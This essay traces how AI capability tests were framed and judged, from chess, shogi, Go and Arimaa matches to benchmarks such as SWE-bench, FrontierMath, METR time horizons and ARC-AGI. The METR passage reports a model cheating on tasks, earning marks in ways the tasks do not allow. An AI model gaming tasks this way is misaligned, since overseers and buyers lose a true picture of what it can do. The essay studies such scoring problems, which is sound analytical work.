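For about fifty years, the most closely watched tests of AI were matches between a program and a strong human player at a board game. In *How Will Artificial Intelligence Change the World?* (2015), a set of lecture slides, the computer scientist Hitoshi Matsubara lists the attractions of games: the rules are clear, a win or a loss settles the score, some games are much harder than others, and there are strong human players to aim at. A sceptic could therefore state a test in one sentence, and several did. They usually said whom the program had to beat, and sometimes by when, but they seldom said how many games it had to win, on what computer, or what each side could learn about the other beforehand. The value of the result depended on those details.

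### Chess before Deep Blue

In 1957 Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, noting that chess programs still played badly and that a ten-year-old had beaten one. In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His opponents were delighted, but Dreyfus replied that he had described the programs of the time and had never said that no program could beat him.

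Dreyfus's reply was fair, but the game had tested very little. He was a weak amateur, and nobody had agreed beforehand what a win for Mac Hack would mean. The win showed that programs had improved since the ten-year-old beat one, but not whether they would reach the limits Dreyfus expected. The ten years in which Simon and Newell had predicted a program would become world champion were nearly over, and no program was close.

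David Levy, a Scottish International Master (the title below grandmaster), set a much clearer test in 1968. After Levy beat John McCarthy at chess at a party, McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that it would not. *Levy versus Chess 1978*, on the Chessprogramming wiki, specifies that the program had to beat Levy in a tournament match within that time. Donald Michie, Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki later joined McCarthy's side, and the stake more than doubled, according to the wiki.

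In 1973 Levy wrote that he would clearly win, that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and that he doubted any program would earn his own title before the end of the century. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in a formal challenge match until 1977, because no program was good enough until Chess 4.5 began to do well. In August and September 1978 he played its successor, Chess 4.7, which ran on a mainframe in Toronto. Levy lost one game but won the match 3½ to 1½, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. In a letter the following February, reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, he reported that McCarthy, Michie and Papert had all paid promptly.

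The bet named the player, the kind of match and the deadline, so nobody could dispute who had won. But its result was a poor guide to what would happen later. The believers lost a claim about 1978, and a program could still have beaten Levy in 1979. He kept accepting challenges, beat the program Cray Blitz in 1984, and lost all four games to another, Deep Thought, in 1989. He called his account of that match "The End of an Era", according to the Chessprogramming wiki. He would therefore have won a twenty-year bet too, with about a year to spare, but his doubt about the International Master title was wrong by a decade.

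The computer scientist Edward Fredkin avoided the problem of a single deadline by endowing a prize with three awards around 1980: $5,000 for the first program to earn a master's rating, $10,000 for the first to play at International Master level, and $100,000 for the first to beat the reigning world champion. Belle won the smallest award in the early 1980s, and Deep Thought won the next at the end of the decade. The series of awards let onlookers see how far programs had come, whereas Levy's bet could only be won or lost. The lower awards were also based on better evidence than the top one, because a player earns a rating over many games against many opponents.

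### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Deep Blue, the IBM machine whose builders eventually won the $100,000, first played the world champion Garry Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game but lost the match 4 to 2. IBM strengthened it, and it won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

Kasparov's second match against Deep Blue was level after five games, with one win each and three draws, and he lost the sixth after a bad mistake early on. Matsubara, in *Professional Shogi Players versus Computer Shogi*, thinks Kasparov was probably still the stronger player, and that he lost to a machine that, unlike him, felt no pressure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the match as the point at which chess programs became superhuman. Later results fit Matsubara's reading better. In 2002 and 2003, leading players drew three matches against programs on commercially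 available computers, and programs began to win such matches decisively only in 2005 and 2006. But those programs ran on weaker hardware than Deep Blue, so the comparison isn't exact.

IBM's team also had all of Kasparov's games, Matsubara writes, while Kasparov's side received no information about Deep Blue and could not prepare for it. This led some people to doubt that the match was fair. It also meant that Kasparov had to guess the reasons for the machine's moves. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* recounts how an illogical sacrifice in the first game made him suspect that a person had intervened or that the machine had shown a flash of creativity. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, revealed long afterwards that the move was a glitch. The program had failed to find a best move and picked one at random. Kasparov could have ruled out both explanations if he had seen the machine's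 records that evening.

Deep Blue refuted Douglas Hofstadter's forecast more clearly than any other. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. After the first match, in 1996, he told The New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that this didn't diminish Kasparov, since a machine can play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

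Hofstadter was right to stop trusting chess as a proxy, and he openly admitted his error. But in his 1996 remark he did not say what machine performance he would accept instead.

### Shogi and the 2010 challenge

Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. This makes it harder for computers than chess. Matsubara puts the number of possible games at about 10²²⁰, compared with 10¹²⁰ for chess. Programmers started working on shogi only in the 1970s, and professionals had time to watch the chess matches and think about facing programs themselves.

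In 1996 a shogi yearbook asked professionals when a computer would beat a professional. By the usual account, Toshiyuki Moriuchi said 2010, Yoshiharu Habu said 2015 and Kunio Yonenaga said never. An active male professional first lost an even game to a program in a public match in 2013, so Moriuchi's date was three years early and Habu's two years late. Yonenaga had himself lost to a program in 2012, after retiring. Some accounts say Habu was predicting his own defeat. If so, his forecast was never tested, because he did not play in the later series of matches against programs.

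Professionals could also decide whether a test took place at all. In September 2005 a program called TACOS nearly beat one, and the Japan Shogi Association banned its members from playing computers in public without permission. The professional Kazuki Kimura explains in *Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 lecture, that a casual defeat would have damaged the standing of professionals, and that Yonenaga, who then led the association, wanted any such match to be a big event with a sponsor. Both reasons are understandable, but the ban gave the association control over the timing of matches when it had the most to lose from a defeat. For several years, programs mostly had to play amateurs instead.

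On 2 April 2010 the Information Processing Society of Japan delivered a formal written challenge to the Japan Shogi Association. Matsubara and Shiratori (2010) describe the plan in *The Information Processing Society Challenges the Japan Shogi Association*. The program would first play a leading woman professional, then move on to a male professional if it won or go back to playing an amateur if it lost. The final goal was to beat a top professional within a few years. The society had hoped to finish by 2010, its fiftieth anniversary, but a sponsor withdrew and the financial crisis of 2008 made it hard to find another. Hideyuki Nakashima, who chaired the project, worried that by the time a match took place the programs would be too strong for an interesting contest.

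The society's program, Akara 2010, beat Ichiyo Shimizu in 86 moves at the University of Tokyo on 11 October 2010. Each side had three hours, followed by a minute per move. Akara combined four existing programs, which voted on every move. The strongest had three votes and the others two each, and Akara spent longer on a move when they disagreed. With the complaints about Deep Blue in mind, the developers explained the system to Shimizu beforehand and gave her the four programs to practise against, though in the match they ran on more than a hundred computers. The developers later published Akara's thinking logs, as *Shimizu versus Akara 2010* (2011) describes.

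Before the game, Matsubara told reporters that he was 95% sure of winning, but he admitted afterwards that he had thought about 75%. He therefore believed defeat was about five times as likely as he had claimed, and a sceptic who took the public figure seriously would have greatly overestimated his confidence. He and Nakashima did at least have something at stake, since they were going to shave their heads if Akara lost.

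Many people complained that it was unfair to use over a hundred computers, or four programs, against one woman. Matsubara answered that the machines needed all that power against such a capable player, and that all software consists of several parts. His answer holds for measurement, provided that the claim is about the whole system. A less common objection, that human preparation helped beat Shimizu, seems stronger. Akara's developers had studied her past games and chosen the opening themselves, to steer her away from the slow positions that computers handled badly.

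### The Denō-sen and the society's declaration

A different organiser, the company behind the video service Niconico, ran the matches that followed, known as the Denō-sen. Yonenaga played in 2012 after long practice against the program. He opened with a strange king move that he hoped would confuse it, but he lost. Kimura says professionals learned little from the game because Yonenaga had retired years before and his tactics were so unusual.

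In 2013 five active shogi professionals each played a different program. The programs won three games, lost one and drew one. *The Computer Shogi Programs That Beat Active Professionals* (2013) reports that in the last game GPS Shogi used about 700 computers to beat Hiroyuki Miura, who had finished second in the top professional class. For 2014 the organisers allowed each program only one six-core processor, froze the programs after a qualifying tournament and let the professionals practise against them. The programs still won 4–1. This was better evidence than the more spectacular win over Miura, because sceptics could no longer attribute the result to massive hardware or to the professionals' unfamiliarity with the programs.

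The professionals recovered in 2015 and won 3–2, evidently helped a great deal by their access to the programs. Takuya Nagase beat Selene by declining to promote a bishop, a legal but rare choice that the program could not process. Chikara Akutsu led AWAKE into a trap that amateurs had already discovered, and the program's developer resigned after 21 moves.

That autumn the Information Processing Society nevertheless declared its project complete. In *Declaration of the End of the Computer Shogi Project* (2015), Matsubara conceded that since the project began no program had played a top professional, by which he meant someone who had held several major titles for several years. But he wrote that an analysis had found that programs had caught up with such players by February 2015, meaning they would probably win more than half of a large number of games. He concluded that the society had effectively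 achieved its aim.

This replaced the original test with one that is harder to pass by luck, since a majority over many games is stronger evidence than victory in one match. Matsubara also stated openly that the promised match had not happened. However, he published the new standard and the verdict together, and he had led the development side. The article by Yoshiyuki Kotani that he cites for the position in February 2015 appeared in August 2014, so it could at most have been a projection. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship* (2015) also rated the top programs equal to the top humans. Still, the society would have had a stronger case if it had written down in 2010 what it would accept if no champion agreed to play.

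In 2017 Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi, played two games against the program Ponanza and lost both. Kimura says the organisers gave each side five hours of thinking time because three seemed a little short and six would tire the human player.

Kimura is frank about how his opinion changed. In 2005 he lost an exhibition game to a program and was sure he would win the next one. In 2014 he heard Hiroyuki Iida, a former professional who had become a researcher, say that a program could beat professionals even if it started without its rook, and wondered what he was talking about. After Sato's defeat, Kimura noticed that Ponanza had won all its games in the series since 2013, and decided that it had probably overtaken professionals long before he was willing to admit it. The evidence had been public, but professionals seem to have accepted it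 only when the title-holder lost.

### Go and Arimaa

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. A weaker player can start with extra stones, and the number needed for an even contest measures the gap between the two players. The Ing Foundation in Taiwan used this scale to set prizes for Go programs from 1985 to 2000, offering more than a million dollars for a program that could win without a handicap. The last payment went to the program Handtalk in 1997, for beating young amateurs with an eleven-stone start. When the offer expired, nobody had claimed even the nine-stone prize.

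The failure of Go programs in the 1990s showed their limits at the time, but it gave people almost no basis for predicting when a program would win. In July 1997, soon after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. He was right that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat the existing programs within months, but he had no comparable basis for his estimate of a hundred years.

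Go programs then improved quickly with Monte Carlo search, which chooses a move by playing out huge numbers of partly random games. In *Something Seems to Lie Beyond Where We Can See* (2013), the professional O Meien estimated that programs had gained about one handicap stone a year for almost a decade. That year two programs each played a professional with a four-stone head start, and one of the programs won. But O saw no progress over the previous twelve months, and could not tell whether the current approach would ever produce an even match. In spring 2015 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2015), advertising a public match, still rated Go programs only as strong amateurs, at fifth or sixth dan.

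In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 behind closed doors. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Lee had expected to lose at most one game. He had seen the games against Fan Hui and correctly judged that that version of the program was not good enough to beat him, but AlphaGo had trained for five more months since then. Studying a program's past games helps a human player much less if the developers can change the program before the match.

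Omar Syed, a computer engineer, drew on the experience of chess when he designed Arimaa with his young son. Arimaa uses a chess set, but a player makes up to four steps in each turn, so a player typically has thousands of possible turns to choose from, compared with a few dozen moves in chess. Syed offered $10,000 to the first developer whose program won the Arimaa Challenge before 2020. The program had to run on inexpensive, ordinary hardware and win its match against each of three human defenders, and the public could play against it before the contest. No program won the prize for more than a decade, until David Wu's Sharp did so in 2015 by winning seven of nine games.

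Syed set the most careful rules described here, fixing the deadline, the hardware and the number of opponents years before any program came close to winning. But Arimaa was not an important game, and few people outside its small community noticed Sharp's win. AlphaGo's match a year later had looser rules but was news around the world.

### How much each score proved

A likelihood ratio shows how little a short match can settle. Suppose that a stronger program would win 60% of the decisive games against a certain opponent, while a weaker one would win 40%, with draws equally common for both. Each win is then 1.5 times as likely from the stronger program (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each loss is 1.5 times as likely from the weaker one. Draws make no difference. The whole result gives:

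likelihood ratio = 1.5^(wins − losses)

| Program | Opponents | Computer | What the humans could study | Program's result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.7, 1978 | Levy, who had made the bet | Mainframe | An earlier version, which Levy had played | 1 win, 3 losses, 1 draw | 0.44 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | World champion | Special-purpose machine | Almost nothing about the new version | 2 wins, 1 loss, 3 draws | 1.5 |
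| Akara, 2010 | Leading woman professional | More than 100 computers | The four component programs | 1 win | 1.5 |
| Denō-sen programs, 2014 | Five professionals | One processor each | The frozen programs | 4 wins, 1 loss | 3.4 |
| Sharp, 2015 | Three leading Arimaa players | Inexpensive ordinary computer | The program, in public games | 7 wins, 2 losses | 7.6 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Lee Sedol | Large cluster | Games by an earlier version | 4 wins, 1 loss | 3.4 |

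By this measure, Deep Blue's win over six games was no stronger evidence than Akara's win in one. Someone who thought beforehand that Deep Blue had a 50% chance of being the stronger player should have raised that only to 60%. To match the strict party test's ratio of 30, a program would need nine more wins than losses. Ponanza's two wins over Sato give a ratio of only 2.25, but its full record in the series, seven wins and no losses, gives about 17. Kimura and his colleagues would have done better to follow the program's full record than to wait for a match against the title-holder.

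The ratios depend on the gap between the two hypotheses. If one hypothesis is that the program wins 80% of decisive games and the other is that it wins 20%, each win beyond the number of losses multiplies the odds by four, so AlphaGo's 4–1 result gives a ratio of 64. A short match can therefore show that a program is not outclassed, but it can't show which of two nearly equal players is stronger. The Denō-sen figure also treats five different programs as one.

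Playing several opponents guards against one person's bad day or lack of preparation. With a limit on hardware, a win shows that an affordable machine can do this, not just that some machine can. Giving the human player access to the program before the match makes a win more convincing, because the player has had a chance to find its faults. But this works only if the developers freeze the program, as they did in the 2014 Denō-sen.

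### What the wins left open

A match victory is good evidence that a program is strong at the game, but not that it can do anything else. In 2017 DeepMind partly addressed this limitation with AlphaZero, which used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go, although DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. In a 100-game shogi match against Elmo, that year's computer champion, AlphaZero won 90 games, lost 8 and drew 2.

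Victories over champions also proved a poor guide to how a program would cope with an opponent looking for its weaknesses. David Wu, who had won the Arimaa prize, later wrote KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until too late. The attacking program was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play.

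The weakness was hard to remove. In 2024 the researchers tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and building a Go program on a different kind of neural network. Newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games, respectively.

KataGo would still beat a champion who played normally, but its weakness violates an assumption behind the ratios in the table, that each game is independent and has the same odds. Its thousands of earlier wins did not reveal the weakness because no opponent in those games had exploited it. A claim that a system works reliably even when somebody has a motive to make it fail needs to be tested against such a person. The professionals' practice for the 2015 Denō-sen came close to such a test.

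The standard of human play can also change. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* describes a study of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, each rated by a program other than AlphaGo. The quality of play was roughly constant for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players were making original moves earlier in their games, and the researchers thought memorising the machine's moves could not fully explain the improvement. "Better than a professional" was therefore a slightly higher standard in 2021 than in 2015, so a criterion that uses such a phrase should give the year.

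### Whether people could have seen the defeats coming

Anyone who followed the ratings of chess programs had plenty of warning that a program would eventually beat the champion. AI Impacts examined a list that a Swedish association compiled from thousands of games between programs on standard hardware. From 1984 to 2018, the best program's rating never jumped by as much as ten years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled about four years of progress, and happened when the association introduced faster computers and a much stronger program at the same time. Deep Blue's special hardware kept it off this list, so nobody could have predicted the date of Kasparov's defeat from the ratings. But the ratings showed that programs were improving steadily and would eventually beat a champion who stayed at the same level.

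Shogi had a similar record. The top programs reached first amateur dan in about 1995 and then gained roughly a rank every two years, reaching fifth dan by 2003 to 2005. In *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004*, Takizawa expected a program to beat a professional "in the near future", which was right but hard to get wrong because it gave no date. Matsubara made a riskier forecast after the Akara game, that programs would reach the level of top professionals by 2015 at the latest. That seems to have been about right, though Matsubara himself announced that they had reached it.

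Go is the exception. In 2012 the program Zen beat the professional Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone start, and O's rate of a stone a year would have brought even games in 2016, the year Lee lost. But Zen and its rivals improved more slowly than that. On 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's match with Lee ended, Zen beat the former champion Koichi Kobayashi with a three-stone start. To judge by those two games, the older kind of program had gained one stone in four years. DeepMind closed the rest of the gap by combining search with neural networks trained on human games and on games the program played against itself. O had read the public evidence correctly in 2013. For about three months after October 2015, while the win over Fan Hui was still secret, even someone who followed every published result would have rated the best program several stones too low.

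## Fixed benchmarks and exams

Testers can run a benchmark on every new system because it doesn't require a champion who is willing to play, which the shogi programmers found they needed for a match. An exam is a benchmark written for people. Both reduce many successes and failures to one number, and a sceptic can learn a lot by asking how the testers arrived at it.

### How answers become a score

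SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming, shows how a fixed benchmark usually works. Each problem is a fault reported in a real open-source program. The model receives the report and the program's code, and writes a change to the code. The testers then run automatic checks, including some that failed because of the fault and some that already passed. The model solves the problem only if every check now passes, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves. SWE-bench Verified, the version that companies have quoted most, has 500 problems.

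Other benchmarks have more lenient or stricter scoring rules. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes several that OpenAI quoted in November 2026. Agents' Last Exam has a measure that gives partial credit. On a benchmark of legal assignments, a single invented citation reduces the main mark to zero. On a third, which uses real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI counted only the questions that its Astra model answered correctly on all five separate attempts, and the model scored 62.5%. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would get about 91% on a single attempt, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the single-attempt score is probably between 62.5% and 91%.

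Luck matters too, because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different score. With *n* questions and a true success rate *p*, the usual margin of error is about:

2 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a system that succeeds half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 4 or 5 percentage points on a test of 500 questions and about 15 points on a test of 43.

### Memorised answers and faulty questions

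Contamination raises a score in a simple way. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and can solve a share *p* of the other questions, then:

score = c + (1 − c) × p

A model that can solve half the questions but has memorised 30% of the answers will score 65%. Faulty questions usually lower a model's score, because a correct answer earns no marks.

In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and a harder relative, SWE-bench Pro. The February audit of Verified found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that scores well above 84% must therefore have passed some checks that a good programmer could fail. It may have written its solution in the expected form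 by chance, or remembered the original repair. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

The research group Epoch AI also found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, and published a corrected edition in June 2026. The hardest part, Tier 4, now has 43 problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The corrections cannot explain most of that rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect system could still have scored 58%. Epoch also made the corrections before Astra's result, so it did not tailor them to Astra. A stronger objection is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and can see many of the problems and solutions,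 although Epoch holds some back.

A model can also benefit from training on a test's format without seeing its questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility about Claude Opus 5. In July 2026, the model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, almost four times the previous record. Anthropic had developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. Guanghan Ning then tried Opus 5 on Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzle games, where its lead over its predecessor was much smaller. When one game combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. Ning says this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. ARC-AGI's designers share the concern. *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), reported new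 forms of contamination.

### Time horizons and cheating

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a set of tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR first measures how long skilled people take over each task. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve, which has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. If *b* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks.

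In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how they score runs in which the model cheated, meaning that it earned the mark in a way the task does not allow. Counting those runs as failures gives the shortest horizon, and counting them as successes gives the longest. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was about 12 hours, so Sol's horizon could be anywhere from about the same length to more than twenty times as long, depending on the scoring.

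A buyer should count cheating as failure, since the work does not get done. But when a model cheats, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. The two longer figures are doubtful because METR had said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A forecaster who had written only "a horizon of 48 hours on METR's test" would now be arguing with her opponent about which figure to use.

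### What Chollet said ARC-AGI scores would mean

François Chollet's ARC-AGI series is the best case for studying moved goalposts, because he repeatedly said in advance what a result would and would not show. *On the Measure of Intelligence* introduced the first version in 2019. Each grid puzzle has a new rule, so that memory helps as little as possible. Chollet proposed that if a program could solve the puzzles as well as people do, users could teach an AI a wide range of tasks from a handful of examples. He also listed weaknesses in the test.

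Language models' scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Programs that competitors built for the puzzles did much better. The best scores on the private puzzles were 30% in 2023 and 53% in 2024, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the competition.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were different. He called the result a surprising step up and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". A sceptic ought to announce this kind of change of view when an AI passes the test.

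In the same announcement, Chollet said that passing ARC-AGI would not mean achieving AGI, and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected o3 to score under 30% on the second version, which was not yet out. More generally, he said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the next month scored below 10%, so Chollet's forecast held. The best competition entry that year reached only 24%, and ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI still needed new ideas. By July 2026, less than eighteen months after ARC-AGI-2 appeared, Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on it and 97.5% on the first version, which had also once been nearly impossible for AI.

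### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that have no instructions. A player must explore, work out what counts as winning, and apply what they learn to harder levels. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people, so winning inefficiently earns less credit. "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%", ARC Prize wrote in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* when it launched the test in March 2026.

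This comparison overstated the average person's performance. ARC Prize meant that people could solve every game, not that a typical person would get full marks. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from logs of human games that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI stood to benefit from a lower human baseline, but its estimate is closer to what most people would mean by "human level".

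Descriptions of the baseline also differ. The Decoder reported at the launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten people. In September, ARC Prize described it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the median number of actions among players who completed a level. The median is easier to beat, although it leaves out people who gave up or failed.

OpenAI objected mainly to the harness, which ARC Prize kept deliberately plain for all models. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, and dropped the oldest part of a game's record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two of its ordinary settings, one to keep the reasoning and the other to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens (pieces of text). The original score was therefore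 low partly because the harness did not draw out all that the model could do.

By then people had also built harnesses specially for the games. The Decoder reports that a model using one of these harnesses scored 97.1% on a game its designers knew and 0% on a new one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that a harness containing knowledge of the benchmark was off limits, but general settings available to every customer were fair if the testers reported them and the cost. He said this in July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew how Astra would do.

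In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. The run with OpenAI's settings also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Astra still scored 96.7% with those settings when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so the memory features made far more difference than extra reasoning.

The table adds the results from December 2026. They come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on a small technology site, and need more caution than ARC Prize's own figures.

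| Date | System | Standard harness | Developer's memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models at launch | 0.26% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

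Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage did too. The fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's score in one generation of models.

Astra's score of 62.7% is the better one for comparing models, because every model played under the same conditions. Its score of 99.9% is better for testing the claim that some available system can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, because customers can use the same settings. With those settings, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A sceptic who had accepted Chollet's July rule could not fairly dismiss that result as a trick of the harness.

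### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

ARC Prize called Astra's result a "step-function change" and said that the model had met the bar set by ARC-AGI-3, but added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Someone who had seen AI systems beat three versions of the test could see this disclaimer as another case of raising the standard after AI has met it.

Chollet's earlier statements mostly clear him. He said in 2024 that passing the first version of ARC-AGI would not mean AGI. In March 2026, Semafor reported him as saying that any rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would represent real progress towards AGI, and his foundation said so when scores did rise rapidly. The plan to replace the test was also made in advance. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), ARC Prize announced annual versions up to a fifth while the leading models were still scoring below 1% on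 the third.

The foundation also admitted that it had wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games the AI solved. Astra needed about half as many. ARC Prize now believes that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

The record is less clear on what a pass would mean. ARC Prize said in September that it had made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, but the launch announcement contains no such caveat. Semafor reported that, according to the foundation, the test would signal when true AGI arrived. A reporter's paraphrase is weaker evidence than the foundation's own words, and ARC Prize may have given the caveat elsewhere. But a reader who relied on the announcement and the press could reasonably have expected a high score to mean more than the foundation later said it would.

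ARC Prize did well on two parts of the rule for fair revision. It said what the pass showed, and it acknowledged that the test is limited because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It was vaguer about how much its own view had changed. "Meaningful progress towards generalization" could describe a large or small change of belief, and ARC Prize has never named a score on any version of the test that would make it say AGI had arrived.

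The next version, ARC-AGI-4, will be a harder test of Chollet's consistency. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027 and to aim it at invention, meaning tasks that require new ideas. The test will fit the standard Chollet gave in 2024 if ordinary people can do these tasks easily. If only unusually inventive people can, he will be requiring something of AI that he did not require then. ARC Prize could defend that choice by citing its broader definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can. It should say which standard it is using, and publish results from ordinary people, before it tests any AI system.

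OpenAI was also selective. Its launch post for Astra quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said the model had effectively reached human parity "on the benchmark". That qualifier matters because parity on these games is a much smaller claim than AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

### What makes a score count for a sceptic

The ARC-AGI-2 competition of 2026 came closer than any other test described here to satisfying a sceptic. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set the pass mark in advance at 85% of a private set of puzzles, to be solved within limits on computing. Four teams passed. Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative won with 91.25%. Her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, states that her system used open-source AI and had no internet access. The winners published their methods, so anyone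 can inspect them.

Private questions are the first requirement, because a developer cannot train on answers it has never seen. They don't protect against training on similar puzzles, which was Ning's concern about Opus 5. To test a company's model, ARC Prize normally has to send the questions to the company's computers, so it calls that set "semi-private". Programs in the competition ran offline, so the questions could not reach their developers this way.

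Who gives the test also matters. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should say what they changed. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical, using the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves.

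An outside tester may have conflicts of interest too. ARC Prize said when it announced its programme of verified scores that five AI companies were sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3. It also appointed an independent academic panel to audit its testing. A public body that relies on such a test should know who pays for it. The sponsorship does not show that the results are wrong, and ARC Prize's refusal to endorse the AGI claim suggests some independence.

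A cost limit stops a developer from passing a test by spending more than anyone could afford to repeat. In 2024, o3's second score was above the 85% mark that ARC Prize had set for its main prize, but its score within the cost limit was about nine points short. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows the cost per task beside each score, so readers can apply their own limits. A limit should come with a date for repeating the test, because computing gets cheaper and an objection based only on expense may soon be out of date.

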